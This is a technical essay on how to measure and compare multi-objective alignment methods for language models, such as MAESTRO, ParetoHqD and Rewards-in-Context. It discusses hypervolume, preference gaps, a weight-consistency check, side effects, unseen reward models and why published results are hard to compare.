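All three measures use a weighted sum, so they depend on the scale of each reward. A developer should put the scores on a common scale before calculating the measures.

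### Checking that each request moves the scores the right way

A simple inequality can catch errors that a summary number hides. Let J be the average scores at weights w, and J′ those at weights w′. If the model maximizes the weighted sum in both cases, then w · J ≥ w · J′ and w′ · J′ ≥ w′ · J. Adding the two gives

(w′ − w) · (J′ − J) ≥ 0.

This also holds for training with a KL penalty of fixed strength, because the penalty terms cancel in the addition. If the two aims are harmlessness and helpfulness, raising the weight on harmlessness should therefore never reduce the harmlessness score minus the helpfulness score.

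Suppose a model's average rewards are (0.6, 0.6) at equal weights and (0.5, 0.7) at weights of (0.6, 0.4). The dot product of the change in weights and the change in rewards is 0.1 × (−0.1) + (−0.1) × 0.1 = −0.02, so the model moved the wrong way. A tiny negative value may be noise, but a large one means the control is faulty or training is far from finished. The check works for any number of objectives, even when there are too many to plot.

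Xu and colleagues, who developed Meta-Aligner, found that raising a weight in Rewards-in-Context sometimes lowered the score for the same aim. On harmlessness and humour, the method scored remarkably well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its results then got worse. The two good points would raise the hypervolume, and any later points that they dominate would not affect it.

A model can also change qualities of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tests models on rewriting texts and distinguishes miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested quality, from side effects, which are changes in other qualities. If a user asks for simpler language and the rewrite is also half as long, the change in length is a side effect. Side effects were common even in strong models, and reinforcement learning improved control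 but did not remove them.

The sample responses in ParetoHqD show a possible side effect. A user called Black Lives Matter stupid and asked for the model's view. The model trained only for helpfulness described the movement, while the one trained with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness added that it did not agree with "the message". One response proves little, but a shift in political opinion would not show up in those two scores.

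### What the measures show about MAESTRO

Adding the preference gap to the minimum return gives the weighted score of the user a method serves best. The table shows this sum for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, calculated from the five-run averages that Lee and colleagues report.

| Method | Worst-served user | Average (inner product) | Best-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.98 | 2.33 |
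| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 1.12 | 2.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO scores clearly higher for its worst-served user and on average. However, both kinds of soup and Rewards-in-Context do better for their best-served user, and the same is true in humour and helpfulness. Part of MAESTRO's small preference gap therefore comes from a lower score for its best-served user. Lee and colleagues note that its weighted scores are highest at the ends of the range, so someone who cares about only one aim might be better off with a model trained for that aim.

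Panacea has the second-smallest gap but the lowest average. It would look better than Bone Soups if we compared only their gaps, even though Bone Soups scores higher for both its worst-served and its best-served user.

These tables leave out MORLHF. The claim that MAESTRO matches or exceeds separately trained models therefore rests on comparing curves in a chart.

### Aims that barely conflict

On the Reddit summaries, a different method does best on each measure. MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, Bone Soups the highest minimum return, and Rewards-in-Context the smallest gap. Panacea has the highest inner product but the lowest hypervolume.

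The likely reason is that the two aims, summary quality and faithfulness, conflict only slightly. Lee and colleagues measured the conflict between aims by taking pairs of responses from a model trained for neither aim and counting how often the two reward models ranked a pair the same way. Independent reward models would do so for half the pairs. The rate was only 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, so a response that was better on one aim was usually worse on the other. For quality and faithfulness, the rate was 44%.

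If a summary can score high on one aim with almost no loss on the other, much the same summary is best at every set of weights, and the front shrinks towards a single point. This happened when Lee and colleagues used a different reward model, "deberta", for summary quality. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical summaries at all weights, and even separate MORLHF models spread out only slightly. A short front on such a task doesn't mean the method failed.

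Xu and colleagues tested Meta-Aligner on the same pair, deberta and faithfulness. They also plotted deberta against the original quality score, although both estimate how good people would find a summary. A method that leads on these charts may write better summaries, but its lead is weak evidence that it can control trade-offs. Developers can run the agreement test before training, since it needs only the starting model and the reward models.

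### Why published results are hard to compare

The ParetoHqD tests covered five sets of weights for MORLHF and MODPO and 11 for the other methods. Testing more sets of weights can increase the measured hypervolume even if the true front is the same. For example, if the true front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), five evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 0.375 and 11 have 0.45, which is 20% more. A 20% correction would raise MODPO from 0.51 to about 0.61, close to Rewards-in-Context at 0.63 but still far below ParetoHqD at 0.75. Calculating every method's hypervolume at the same five sets of weights would remove the problem.

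Training times differ even more between papers. One MORLHF run took about 455 GPU hours in the ParetoHqD tests (2,272.84 for five) and about 9 in the MAESTRO tests (101.94 for eleven). The datasets explain part of this 49-fold difference, since HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training examples and BeaverTails 30,000. The ParetoHqD tests also used older GPUs, with 32 GB of memory each compared with 80 GB. But for Rewards-in-Context, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, the two papers' training times differ only by a factor of 6.6. Reinforcement learning evidently took far more GPU time in the ParetoHqD setup than in the MAESTRO setup, so the 8.95 hours for MAESTRO and 55.87 for ParetoHqD don't show which method needs less compute.

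The ranking of methods also changes from paper to paper. Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in the ParetoHqD tests (0.63 versus 0.36) but a lower one in the MAESTRO tests (6.60 versus 8.79). Both papers used Llama-2 7B and the same kind of reward models. Rewards-in-Context produced a smooth, well-spread front in *MATO* (2026), which varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, but Xu and colleagues call the method extremely volatile.

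Some of these differences probably come from how well each team tuned its baselines. Lee and colleagues found that the front of Bone Soups collapsed at 0.6, the setting its own paper recommends, so they used 0.7. A team that copied the recommended value would have reported much weaker results for Bone Soups.

Reporting only the highest rewards can also hide failures. Agnihotri does this for the methods compared with MOPO, so the results don't show whether those methods met each request.

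No published study seems to compare MAESTRO and ParetoHqD directly. Neither method appears in the other's experiments, and Meta-Aligner's comparison omits both. A fair test would use the same base model, training data, prompts and weights for both methods, fix the reference point in advance and include several seeds. It would also need scores from reward models that neither method had used.

### Unseen reward models

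Training steers the language model toward responses that a reward model scores highly, including any that it overrates. If the same reward model is used in the test, it will overrate those responses again. A different reward model may not overrate them, and using one takes little work because the developer can rescore the existing responses. Rewards-in-Context failed when the MAESTRO tests checked it with a different reward model, and ParetoHqD has not yet been checked this way.

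The second reward model should learn from different human judgements, because a new network trained on the same comparisons may pick up the same faults, such as a preference for refusals. If the two reward models disagree sharply at some preference weights, the developer should read the responses generated at those weights before trusting either score.

Even an unseen reward model measures only what it learned to recognise. The "humour" score in the MAESTRO experiments comes from a classifier that scores short, casual replies higher than long explanations, so the prompt instructed the model to "keep it brief and casual" and to ask quick questions or add playful asides. A reply may therefore score highly because it is chatty, even if it isn't funny.

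### Human judges, model judges and broken text

Human judges can notice problems that reward models miss, and a strong language model can stand in for them on larger samples. Either kind of judge should rate responses on one objective at a time, without knowing which method trained the model that wrote them. A judge who picks the better response overall has to weigh the objectives against each other, and may not weigh them as the user requested.

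The precision of a win rate depends on the number of prompts. With 100 comparisons, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 2,000, the margin is about 2 points.

The developer should also count collapsed responses separately at each set of weights, because an average over all the sets can hide those where many responses collapse. Gu and colleagues observed that repetition in Rewards-in-Context got worse as the weight on harmlessness rose, but their table gives only the average rate.

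A model with a low collapse rate can still give inaccurate responses. Gu and colleagues describe the web addresses in some of ParetoHqD's refusals as helpful information. Language models often invent such addresses, and neither a count of repeated phrases nor a helpfulness score would detect the invented ones. A developer can check the addresses by opening them.

### Newer models, more aims and real users

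Much of the evidence comes from Llama-2 7B, released in 2023, and a newer base model can change the trade-off. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models that adapt to examples of the desired preferences, measuring accuracy separately on prompts that should be answered and prompts that should be refused. With the same method, Qwen3-4B had a consistently higher hypervolume than Llama-3.2-3B, and at some settings it was accurate on both kinds of prompt.

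It is hard to tell whether a method caused a result when the model also differs. Liu and colleagues tested Preference Orchestrator on LLaMA-7B for the older assistant and summary tasks and on Qwen2.5-7B for another dataset, so both the model and the task changed. Meta-Aligner uses the newer Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but Xu and colleagues judged its Pareto fronts by their position on charts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* also includes experiments on a Qwen3 model, but they cover only two objectives at a time.

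Tests with more than three aims are uncommon, partly because the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly. Hypervolume also becomes slow to calculate. For the algorithm used in *APEX*, each aim beyond the third multiplies the computation by roughly the number of outcomes. The inner product, the minimum return and the check on neighbouring weights still take little computation, but they cover only the weights the developer chose to test.

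The researchers chose the weights in all of these experiments. A test with real users could let them set their own weights and then show them two responses to their own question, one written for their weights and one for clearly different weights, without saying which is which. If users choose the response written for their weights only half the time, setting the weights makes no difference they can notice, even if the hypervolume is large.
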